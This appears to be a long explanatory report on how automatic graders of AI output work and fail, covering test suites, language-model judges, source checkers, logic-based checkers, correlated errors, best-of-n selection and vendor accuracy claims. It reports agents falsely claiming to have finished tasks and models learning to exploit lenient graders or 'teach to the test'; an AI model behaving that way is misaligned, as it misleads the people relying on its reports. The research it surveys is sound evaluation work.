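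The labelled game would be trivial for a single answer, since a grader could wait for the answer to appear and read its label. In practice, nobody can label every possible statement, so a grader has to generalise from the labels it has. Karbasi and colleagues say their results support training methods that use human feedback. Their theorem shows that wrong examples can supply information that right ones lack, but they leave open how many a detector needs.

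### Checking one's own interpretation of the rules

Many AI developers give their systems written principles, which the systems must interpret. *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2026), a paper from the computational linguistics conference EACL, examines how hard it is for a system to verify its own interpretation. In Young's model, each ambiguous term has two possible meanings, and constraints rule out some combinations. The question is whether any choice of meanings satisfies all the constraints.

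Young's example has three principles:

- "Be helpful" means either giving users what they request or serving their best interests.
- "Be honest" means either not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions.
- "Protect privacy" means either not sharing data with outsiders or not recording conversations.

A system that gives users what they request has to record conversations, and a system that corrects misconceptions has to serve users' best interests. Five of the eight combinations satisfy both constraints. All four combinations of the other meanings are possible if "helpful" means serving users' best interests, but only one is possible if it means giving users what they request.

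With *n* terms there are 2ⁿ combinations, and Young proves that the problem is NP-complete by reduction from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT puzzle gives a list of conditions such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values meets all of them. In the reduction, each variable becomes an ambiguous term with two meanings, and each condition becomes a constraint. A consistent interpretation serves as a certificate, since a program can quickly check it against every constraint.

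Young infers that a system that responds quickly to complex rules can't be completely verifying its interpretation. A worst-case result doesn't support this inference for any particular set of rules. Twenty terms give about a million combinations, which an ordinary computer can check very quickly, and developers could check a fixed set of rules once, before releasing the system. An outside auditor would face the same puzzle, so the difficulty doesn't come from the system checking itself.

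The model also leaves out much of what makes interpretation hard. In the model, someone has already listed the possible meanings and written the constraints, and the test checks only whether a consistent reading exists. In the example, five readings pass, and they differ on all three principles. Young recognises this and defines a second problem, which is whether all consistent readings agree on the terms that matter for safety. Young conjectures that this problem is harder, and suggests that a system should stop or ask a person when the readings disagree. Even a single consistent reading may differ from what the people who wrote the rules intended, because they may have chosen the wrong constraints.

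## How automatic graders of AI output work, and how often they err

Most automatic graders of AI output compare it with a known answer or run tests on it, ask a language model for a verdict, check whether it follows from given sources, or translate it into logic and run a solver. All these methods sometimes pass wrong output or fail right output. Making a grader stricter usually reduces the first kind of error but increases the second.

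A grader's error rate depends on which answers are counted. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a language model's grades for answers to legal questions with people's grades. The model wrongly passed 0.9% of all the answers and wrongly failed 10.8%. Since 28% of the answers were wrong, it passed 3.2% of the wrong answers and failed 15% of the right ones. Of the answers it passed, 1.4% were wrong, and this is the rate that someone relying on a pass needs.

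### Comparing with known answers and running tests

A grader with an answer key takes the final answer from the output, puts it into a standard form so that 0.5 and 1/2 count as the same answer, and compares it with the key. It errs when a right answer has a form that the rules don't cover, or when the key is wrong. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a rule-based matcher with language-model judges on 997 responses to mathematical problems. One of the paper's authors reviewed cases that a judge had accepted and the matcher had rejected, without seeing either verdict. In about 8.7% of the responses, the matcher had rejected a right answer or followed a faulty key. The paper still favors the matcher, because it gives the same verdict every time and people can inspect its rules.

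Faulty comparisons also distort the benchmarks that researchers use to test graders. Many benchmarks for hallucination detectors label an answer by comparing it with a reference answer. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) finds that most errors in these labels are factually correct answers marked as hallucinations. A detector that accepts one of these answers is scored as wrong.

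The usual grader for code is a set of tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. An AI agent receives a description of a problem and writes a patch, a change to the project's code. The grader runs the project's tests, including those the developers wrote for their own fix, and accepts the patch if they all pass.

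One task concerned how Django, a web framework, gives a database password to another program. That program accepts only text, so the developers' fix converts the password to text first. The tests used only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests in two stages. A language model first wrote tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote deliberately faulty patches that still passed, and new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

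Some of these rejections could be mistakes. On 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests at first required details of the developers' own fix, so Yu and colleagues revised or removed those tests. Without those 53 tasks, the stronger tests still reject 1,683 patches. Yu and colleagues describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks with faulty tests, not the share of correct patches rejected. The study therefore doesn't report how often the tests reject correct patches. Even the password example is debatable, because the task, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't text.

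The original tests can also be too strict. OpenAI explains that developers write them to check one particular change, not to accept every valid solution. In an audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 tasks. They found tests that required one particular implementation, and requirements that were missing from the task description. OpenAI had chosen tasks on which models performed inconsistently, so, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* notes, the audit can't show how common these faults are in the whole benchmark. Tests also miss things that a project's maintainers care about, so a maintainer may reject a working patch because the code is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions.

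Better tests can make it rare for a wrong program to pass. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) submitted 216 patches that had passed the tests of a benchmark built from programming contests to the official judge of the contest site LeetCode, which runs a full hidden set of tests. The judge rejected only four, or 1.9%. Contest organisers design their tests to catch wrong programs, whereas the developers who wrote the tests used in SWE-bench had no reason to expect thousands of other people's patches.

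Developers often accept a set of tests if it fails on the faulty program and passes after the reference fix. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that such a set can still accept a wrong patch or reject a right one. Their benchmark measures both errors by running each set of tests on many patches, with 82,579 patches for 619 tasks.

### Language models as judges

A judge model receives the question, the output, grading instructions and sometimes a reference answer. It then writes a verdict the way it writes any other text. No proof or fixed rule connects the evidence to the verdict, so people can estimate a judge's reliability only by comparing its verdicts with grades they trust.

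Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, made this comparison on 1,000 attempted proofs of Olympiad problems, which experts had graded from 0 to 7. Three inexpensive models received each problem, a reference solution and the attempted proof. A proof passed if it scored at least 6, and by this standard the experts passed 341 proofs and failed 659. The counts below follow from the precision and recall that Grayzel reports:

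| Grader | Wrong proofs passed (of 659) | Right proofs failed (of 341) | Share of passes that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63 | 64 | 19% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 38 | 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 183 | 16 | 36% |
| Majority of the three | 107 | 30 | 26% |
| All three must pass | 45 | 76 | 15% |

Requiring a unanimous vote rather than a majority cut the wrong passes by more than half but more than doubled the wrong failures. Some of the wrongly passed proofs were nearly right, because a proof that the experts gave 5 points counts as wrong. On a sample of 200 proofs, two more expensive models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the experts about as often as the two better inexpensive models.

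Other judges are far more lenient. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts and seven models graded more than 1,300 proofs that five models had written for 272 university-level problems. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. Even if Llama 4 Maverick passed every proof the experts passed, it must also have passed about 70% of those they failed.

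Judging is also harder without a reference answer. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tested how well judges grade AI agents' use of software tools, where a program can compute the correct grade. Without a reference answer, six general-purpose judges grading one of the agents scored between 85% and 87% for agreement with the program on easy tasks, and between 69% and 73% on hard tasks. A reference answer raised the scores on hard tasks to between 73% and 78%.

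Judges can also mistake activity for success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that report finishing a task they haven't finished. On one benchmark, it compared these false successes with runs in which the agent admitted failure. Given one run of each type, a judge rated the false success as the clearer failure only 18% to 30% of the time, depending on the judge and its instructions. The paper attributes this to judges treating a long, complex series of actions as evidence of completion, even if none of them changed anything.

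### Checking a text against its sources

A source checker usually splits a text into claims and compares each with a document. It may find that the document supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle it. The checker can be a language model or a smaller model trained for this comparison. It tests whether the source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, so even a perfect checker would reject a true claim that the source doesn't mention.

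Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, using 624 pairs of a claim from a report and the web page it cited. They had deliberately altered about 60% of the claims. One altered claim called a Taylor series a finite sum, although the cited textbook calls it an infinite one. Six models proposed the reference labels, and a person reviewed them all. The cited page supported only 18.4% of the claims, about 115.

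GPT-OSS-120B wrongly rejected 47% of the supported claims, and GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18%. But the other scores that Leung and colleagues report imply that GPT-OSS-120B passed about 2% of the unsupported claims and GPT-5.4-mini about 14%. Because most claims in the report were unsupported, unsupported claims made up more than 40% of those that GPT-5.4-mini passed. The two models have similar F1 scores, 0.65 and 0.67, because F1 combines precision and recall and can hide such differences.

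Leung and colleagues conclude that source checkers' main fault is rejecting good citations, because the models caught between 86% and nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the type of alteration. This is true of the error rates, but three of the eight models passed more claims than had support, so in absolute numbers they made more wrong passes than wrong rejections. All these figures come from a single document designed to be difficult, so the rates on ordinary reports may be quite different.

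Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, note that some benchmarks require a detector to judge a whole response, some to judge each claim, and others to identify the exact words that are wrong. In one test, they scored one annotator's markings of the wrong words as if they were a detector's output, using everything the other annotators had marked as the reference. The average score ranged from 0.07 to 0.75, depending on the scoring rule. A detector's published score therefore depends partly on the benchmark's rules.

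### Translating a text into logic

Amazon offers a commercial grader called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests whether a chatbot's answers follow from a company's written policy. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a paper that first appeared in November 2025, describe how it works:

1. A language model translates the policy into logical rules, which people can then inspect and correct.
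2. Three language models separately translate the customer's question and the chatbot's answer into premises and a conclusion.
3. A solver checks whether the three translations mean the same thing. If they don't, the grader reports that the text is ambiguous.
4. The solver checks whether the rules and premises force the conclusion to be true. The answer passes only if they do.

In the paper's example, a senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to enter a park in the low season, and the chatbot says no. Admission costs $35.75 with the senior discount, a processing fee and tax, but the solver finds a cheaper way to pay. The visitor can buy credits for 60 cents each that count as a dollar towards admission. Using them reduces the senior discount but still lowers the total to $35.34. The answer "no" therefore doesn't follow from the policy, although two Claude models accepted it.

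The solver's reasoning is reliable, but it applies only to the translation. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) warns that a language model may silently choose one of several readings, so the solver checks the wrong specification. For example, An and colleagues found an airline policy that says passengers may get a refund after a five-hour delay but doesn't make clear whether this includes those who flew anyway. Requiring three translations to agree catches some errors, but not those that all three share.

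A language model can also cause errors when it passes the text to the checker. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) examined the mistakes of a grader that turns a user's instructions into logical constraints. In all 23 cases where the grader wrongly passed an output, the language model had altered the output instead of copying it, so the grader checked a different text. The grader wrongly failed an output in 18 cases, 12 of them because the language model misjudged meaning and one because of a constraint that the user had never stated.

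An and colleagues tested Amazon's grader on 563 answers to questions about policy documents, grading each three times. This gave 1,131 decisions about right answers and 558 about wrong ones. They ran other graders on the same answers, including LINC, which also translates text into logic, and a source checker based on the FACTS Grounding benchmark:

| Grader | Right answers passed (of 1,131) | Wrong answers passed (of 558) | Share of passes that were wrong |
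|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |
| FACTS Grounding, one version | 798 | 85 | 9.6% |

Amazon's grader passed 15% of the right answers. The Claude judge passed nearly four times as many, and the answers it passed were only slightly less likely to be right. But it also passed 8.8% of the wrong answers, compared with 1.8% for Amazon's grader. Which grader is better depends on how much harm passing a wrong answer does and on what happens to the answers that don't pass.

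An and colleagues report a "soundness" of 99.4%, meaning that 0.6% of all the grader's decisions passed a wrong answer. The term is stricter in logic, where a sound grader never passes anything wrong. By the paper's measure, a grader that passed nothing would score 100%, and one that passed every answer in this test would still score 67%. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, and they also report the share of right answers that the grader passed.

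The researchers made the wrong answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition or negating a claim, and they note that real chatbots may make different mistakes. The test also used rules that nobody had corrected. In a small test on one airline's policy, several hours of human correction raised the number of right answers passed from 11 to 20 out of 44 and lowered the number of wrong answers passed from two to none, but only about a third of the test cases were kept separate from the correction work.

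### Why graders make the same mistakes

Using several graders together is a weaker safeguard when they tend to make the same errors. Grayzel's three judges wrongly passed about 10%, 18% and 28% of the 659 wrong proofs, and all three passed the same 45. If their errors were independent, all three would have passed only 0.096 × 0.182 × 0.278 ≈ 0.5% of the wrong proofs, or about 3.

Language models used as judges may make the same errors partly because some errors are hard for any reader to find. The models also learn from much of the same text, so a mistake that is common on the internet can appear both in an answer and in a judge's assessment of it. Some apparent shared errors may instead be mistakes in the experts' grades that the judges are compared with.

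Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. They compared 71 models on one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

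Kim and colleagues then used one model as the judge, with its answers as the key for grading the others. The judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marks a wrong answer right whenever its own answer contains the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marks a right answer wrong whenever its own answer is wrong.

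Graders with different designs can still make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared a model called Jev with three ordinary language-model judges on 5,003 human-graded judgements. Jev returns probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts without writing out any reasoning. When Jev was most confident in a wrong verdict, 96.0% of the other judges' verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with 50.3% if the errors had been independent. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to one of these judges therefore raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. Rao and Callison-Burch add that people may follow unstated conventions when they grade, which could explain part of the models' shared disagreement with them.

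Another common check is to ask a model the same question in different words and look for contradictions. This can expose unstable answers, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that it fails when several models consistently give the same false answer, because there is no contradiction to find. Running code or consulting a reliable document helps more in such cases, since it adds evidence that doesn't come from the models' training.

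### Choosing the answer with the best score

Developers often generate many answers to a question and keep the one that a grader scores highest. This can greatly increase the share of wrong answers among those that pass, even if the grader rarely makes mistakes. Suppose that a grader passes any answer that scores at least 80 out of 100, and that a model's answers to a question are of three types (the figures are invented):

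- 50% are right and score 90.
- 49% are wrong and score 30.
- 1% are wrong in a way that the grader misses, and score 95.

The grader gives the wrong verdict on only 1% of answers. But if we generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score, a single misleading answer is enough to outscore all the right ones. The chance that we keep a misleading answer is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. We keep a right answer if there are no misleading ones and at least one right one, which has probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ.

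| Answers generated | Best-scored answer is right | Best-scored answer is wrong but passes | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 2% |
| 6 | 93% | 6% | 6% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% | 63% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 99% | 99% |

Choosing the highest-scoring answer helps at first, because it removes the ordinary wrong answers. Once we generate more than six answers, it does more harm than good, although the grader hasn't changed. The harm comes from preferring the highest score. If we chose at random among the passing answers instead, only 2% of the chosen ones would be wrong, however many we generated.

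Repeated attempts can let a wrong answer pass even when the grader doesn't rank them. If a model can't answer a question and each wrong attempt has a 1% chance of passing, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts will pass.

An and colleagues had a language model revise its answers up to ten times, using a grader's feedback, until the grader passed them. With one version of the FACTS Grounding checker as the grader, the share that passed rose from 38.7% to 100%. A panel of three language-model judges rejected about 46% of the final answers. The panel sometimes rejects right answers, so this isn't the checker's exact error rate. The test also included 14 questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable from the document, and the checker eventually passed an answer to every one.

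When used as the grader, the three-judge panel passed answers to 9 of these 14 questions, and Amazon's grader passed an answer to one. An and colleagues count each of these passes as wrong, although some revised answers might have admitted that the document doesn't settle the question. Amazon's grader was also much stricter overall, passing only 23.6% of answers after ten revisions.

### How selection resembles the programs of the theory

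When a developer retries until an output passes the grader, that output may be right, or it may be a wrong answer that the grader accepts by mistake. Like the `contrary` program, this kind of selection uses the grader's own verdicts to find a case that the grader gets wrong, but it doesn't need the grader's code.

Unlike the halting argument, selection doesn't prove that a grader must have errors. For selection to find a wrong answer that passes, the grader must accept some wrong answers and the model must be able to produce one of them. A correct checker for sorting would pass only properly sorted lists, even if someone generated a billion. But if a grader has a rare error, selection can make that error common among the chosen answers.

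Rice's theorem applies to any grader of AI-written code. A coding agent that keeps revising its program until the tests pass may also end up with one that is wrong only on inputs the tests don't cover.

### What grading teaches a model

Many developers also use graders in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that score well. Training repeats the selection many times, and its effects remain in the model. Leung and colleagues expect a lenient citation judge to teach a model to exploit its leniency, and an overly strict one to teach it to hedge or cite too little. They didn't train a model to test this, but they cite 2026 work by Mahmoud and colleagues in which training against weak judges produced gains that stronger panels of judges did not confirm.

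Yu and colleagues similarly suggest that coding agents learn to "teach to the test". They classified 100 of the patches that their stronger tests had rejected and found that 35 fixed the main case but missed others. This fits their explanation, but human programmers also overlook unusual cases. Better grading can also improve training. Lu and colleagues used their measure of test quality to choose examples for training a model to write tests, and the model also did better at repairing code on three benchmarks.

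In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that common grading rules teach models to guess. Most of the benchmarks they examined give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, while abstaining earns none. A model that admits uncertainty will therefore score lower than an otherwise identical one that always guesses, and developers who choose models by these scores will favour the one that guesses.

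One proposed grading scheme states a confidence threshold *t* in the question and subtracts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) on average. This is above zero, the score for not answering, only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. The scheme works only if the grader can tell right answers from wrong ones. A misleading answer that the grader marks as right still earns full marks.

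If a grader measures only precision, the share of a model's claims that have support, a model can score well by saying very little. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) examined this problem on 7,253 test cases drawn from 157 races, where the complete list of relevant facts was available. The model with the highest precision scored 0.89 but mentioned only 46% of the relevant facts. When Santillana counted coverage as well as support, this model dropped from first place to last.

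## What a vendor's claim to grade correctness can mean

Companies advertise graders and AI tools with phrases such as "99% accurate" and "hallucination-free". The same phrase can describe a useful tool or a useless one, depending on details that advertisements often leave out. A buyer can ask five questions:

1. Which outputs does the claim cover? A tool that grades sorted lists can be perfect, but a tool that grades arbitrary programs can't.
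2. What counts as right? An answer may agree with a document or pass a set of tests and still be false.
3. May the tool abstain? If it may, the buyer also needs to know how often it does.
4. Which error does the figure limit? A tool that rarely passes wrong output may still reject most right output.
5. Who chooses the inputs? An error rate measured on random outputs doesn't carry over to outputs that someone has revised until they passed.

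### Which claims the theorem rules out

Rice's theorem rules out a vendor's claim only if the tool is supposed to accept arbitrary programs, always reach a verdict and never be wrong. "We tell you whether any program meets its specification, every time" therefore can't be true of any product. A tool can catch every wrong program by failing everything, or avoid false alarms by passing everything, but no tool can do both for arbitrary programs and always reach a verdict.

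Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, suggests that lecturers use the theorem to teach "reading marketing language against theoretical limits". After the proof, students would look for products whose claims, taken literally, require deciding a non-trivial semantic property of arbitrary programs. Dougherty writes that the guarantees of such systems "can never be total", and that anyone who deploys a system as if its guarantees were total is making a false claim.

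People can easily apply the theorem too widely, as one of Dougherty's own examples shows. The theorem applies to automated code review, which has to predict what programs will do. Dougherty also includes automated content moderation, but a moderation tool usually judges a finished post, so halting isn't the obstacle. It makes mistakes because people disagree about the rules or because it misreads the post. A total guarantee is also possible for a restricted set of programs, or for one program that comes with a proof.

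Vendors also use Rice's theorem in their marketing. In an essay on the limits of AI, Pentera, a company that sells automated security testing, explains the halting problem and Rice's theorem and concludes that "universal certification is not in the cards". It recommends verification that is "scoped, evidence-based, and continuous". The advice is sensible, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer continuous testing over other methods, and a testing product has the same limits as any other grader. Pentera also lists "Will this AI always produce truthful outputs?" among the semantic properties, although truth depends on the world as well as on the program.

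### The precedent of virus scanners

Buyers of antivirus software have lived with an undecidability result since the 1980s. In *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments*, a paper from 1984, the computer scientist Fred Cohen studied programs that copy themselves into other programs. Cohen proved that no scanner can always distinguish them from harmless ones, using a program like this:

```
maybe_virus():
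    if scanner(maybe_virus) = "virus":
        stop
    else:
        copy this program into another program
```

As with `contrary`, either verdict is wrong.

Since the proof showed that no scanner could always be right, buyers needed another way to compare them. Testers began to run scanners on collections of known viruses and clean files. From 1998 the magazine *Virus Bulletin* gave its VB100 award to products that detected every virus on a list of viruses known to be spreading and raised no false alarms on a set of clean files. A perfect score was possible because both collections were finite. Independent laboratories such as AV-Comparatives now publish detection or protection rates together with the number of false alarms, so a vendor can't do well by flagging everything.

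A virus writer can run a new virus through the scanners on the market and change it until none of them flags it. A scanner's score on last year's viruses doesn't show how it will do against a virus made this way, so testers have to keep collecting new samples.

### What an accuracy figure tells a buyer

Most claims about AI graders are statistical too. Suppose a grader receives 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong. It flags 90% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones. It therefore flags 925 outputs, 450 wrong and 475 right, so slightly more than half of its flags are false. It passes the other 9,075 outputs, including 50 wrong ones.

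The grader's verdict is right for 9,475 of the 10,000 outputs, so its vendor can truthfully advertise an accuracy of 94.75%. A grader that passed everything would score slightly higher, at 95%, because 95% of the outputs are right. But it would let through ten times as many wrong outputs.

The results also depend on how many outputs are wrong to begin with. Here is the same grader with three different customers:

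| Wrong outputs among 10,000 | Flagged | Share of flagged outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs passed | Share of passed outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 585 | 15% | 10 | 0.1% |
| 500 | 925 | 49% | 50 | 0.6% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 95% | 500 | 9.5% |

The first customer pays people to look through hundreds of false alarms. The third customer gets reliable alarms, but almost one in ten of the outputs that pass is wrong. A vendor who reports only one overall figure hides this difference. A buyer who knows both error rates can use a sample of their own outputs to work out how many alarms will be false and how many passed outputs will be wrong.

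A single figure is even less informative when one tool abstains and another doesn't. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) tested two tools on 103 correct programs and 103 incorrect ones. Its own system abstains when it can't support a verdict with a proof, while the other tool, a language-model judge, always gave a verdict. The judge graded 72% of all the programs correctly, and 92% of the verdicts the paper's system gave were correct. To compare the two, a buyer also has to know how many programs got no verdict.

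The judge's errors were also very one-sided. It rejected 56 correct programs but accepted only two incorrect ones, so 47 of the 49 programs it accepted were correct. A buyer who wants only to keep bad programs out might be happy with this judge despite its 72% score, but it would not satisfy one who has to explain each rejection to a programmer, since more than a third of the rejections were mistakes.

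### How much testing a low error rate needs

Vendors sometimes report that a tool made no mistakes in a test. If its true error rate is *p* and the test cases are an independent random sample, the probability of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 3,000 cases and an error rate of 0.1%, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher error rate would make a perfect result even less likely. So 3,000 tests without a failure support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the error rate is below about 0.1%, but not the claim that the tool is never wrong.

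The statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on an error rate at about 3/*n* after *n* tests without a failure. To support a claim of an error rate below one in a million, a vendor would need about three million tests without a failure and would need to know the right verdict in each.

A test can measure how often a grader passes wrong outputs only on the outputs that are wrong, and these are often a small part of the test. If 5% of 3,000 outputs are wrong, there are only 150 of them. If the grader catches all 150, the vendor can conclude only that it probably misses fewer than 2% of wrong outputs. The vendor could test the grader on 3,000 wrong outputs instead, but would have to make or collect them, and deliberately altered answers may be easier to catch than a model's own mistakes.

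The limit also holds only for inputs like those in the test. A grader tested on refund questions may do much worse on medical notes. The limit may not hold for answers that a developer has selected with the grader either, because they aren't a random sample.

### "Up to 99% accuracy"

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has made both a mathematical claim and a statistical one about its Automated Reasoning checks, which translate a policy and a chatbot's answer into logic. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) described automated reasoning tools as "not guessing or predicting accuracy". At general release, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" from large language models. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026)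 gave the same figure.

The words "up to" make 99% a maximum, so a customer who measures 60% hasn't shown that the claim is false. The 2025 announcement also doesn't describe the test behind the figure or define accuracy. The definition matters a great deal, as we can see from the test that An and colleagues, nearly all of them at AWS, published a few months later. The grader passed 169 of 1,131 right answers and 10 of 558 wrong ones, which gives at least five percentages:

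| What "accuracy" could mean | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of right answers that passed | 169 / 1,131 | 15% |
| Share of all answers handled correctly (right ones passed, wrong ones not) | 717 / 1,689 | 42% |
| Share of passes that were right | 169 / 179 | 94% |
| Share of wrong answers that did not pass | 548 / 558 | 98% |
| Share of all decisions that did not pass a wrong answer | 1,679 / 1,689 | 99.4% |

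Taken literally, "accuracy at detecting correct responses" sounds most like the first row. Only the last row, the paper's "soundness" measure, reaches 99%, and a tool can raise its score on that measure by abstaining. AWS may not have used that definition, since the advertised figure may come from a different test, perhaps with policies that people had corrected. Either way, a buyer can't tell from the announcement whether the tool would pass nearly all of their right answers or only a small share of them.

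AWS's documentation is much more careful. According to *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a result of "valid" covers only the parts of a text that the policy's variables capture. In its example, a student writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the tool may find the statement valid. The tool also ignores text unrelated to the policy, so it can't detect off-topic answers.

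According to the documentation, the tool can abstain by reporting that a translation is ambiguous or that a problem is too complex, and customers pay for each request whatever the result. The tool returns findings but doesn't block anything, so the customer has to decide what to do with an answer without a "valid" result.

The earlier statement that these tools don't guess is fair for the solver, but according to the documentation, language models translate the text into logic. *Position* (2026), a paper on combining neural networks with formal checkers, argues that a guarantee still holds after this kind of translation if a sound checker makes the final decision, but that soundness is only probabilistic if a language model makes it. Even with a sound checker, the guarantee doesn't cover the translation itself, for which the evidence can only be statistical.

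A vendor's claim to have "proved" a program correct needs the same care. *Neuro-Formal Verification* also tested an AI agent that wrote and verified proofs without the stages of the paper's main system. The agent "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the incorrect ones, so its proofs did not help tell them apart.

### "Hallucination-free" legal research

Vendors of legal research tools also make claims about correctness, although their tools write answers instead of grading them. Many of these tools use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a database for relevant documents and give them to a language model to write from. LexisNexis, a large legal publisher, advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations" for its tool Lexis+ AI. An executive at its main competitor, Thomson Reuters, said that retrieval-augmented generation reduces hallucinations "to nearly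 zero" in the company's Westlaw tool.

For *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested both companies' products in the spring of 2024. They registered 202 legal questions in advance, so they couldn't select questions after seeing the answers, and graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the statement it was cited for. Refusals and answers without citations counted as incomplete.

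Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. Both specialised tools did better than GPT-4, a general model without access to a legal database, which hallucinated on 43%.

Thomson Reuters' other product, Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI, but abstention again affects the comparison, because 62% of its answers were incomplete, compared with 18% for Lexis+ AI. Among the complete answers, about a fifth of those from Lexis+ AI contained a hallucination, compared with close to half of those from Ask Practical Law AI.

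Magesh and colleagues found that LexisNexis's "hallucination-free" claim can be true only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real legal documents. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it linked to a real case. By that definition, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against school segregation, would also be hallucination-free.

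Dougherty proposes that students who learn to reduce one problem to another also ask what the translation preserves and what it loses. Replacing "Is this legal answer right?" with "Does this link lead to a real case?" makes the question easy for a program to decide, but loses most of what a lawyer wants to know.

A few false answers are enough to refute "hallucination-free", but the percentages are less certain. With 202 questions, sampling error alone gives the 17% a range of about 12% to 22%. Magesh and colleagues also chose the mix of questions, including 22 with a false premise, so a law firm's own questions could give a different rate. The standard for a right answer was not perfectly clear either, since another person who independently graded 48 of the answers gave the same grade on only 41.

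The products have also changed since 2024. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), a review on a website for legal researchers, finds that hallucination rates have fallen fairly consistently with each generation of models. In October 2025 the benchmarking company Vals AI published a newer test, which put 200 questions about US law to ChatGPT and three specialised tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reported that these products were at least as accurate as human lawyers. But *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were missing, so the results don't measure how much Lexis+ AI or Westlaw has improved.

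Vendors can also influence which results buyers see. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that Lexis+ AI took part in an earlier Vals study of other legal tasks, then withdrew from the sections that Vals published. The withdrawal doesn't show that the tool did badly. But if vendors can leave after an evaluation, the published scores may be higher on average than the scores of all the tools tested.

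### How authorities have treated accuracy claims

In 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general considered the company's figures "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its error rate was correct.

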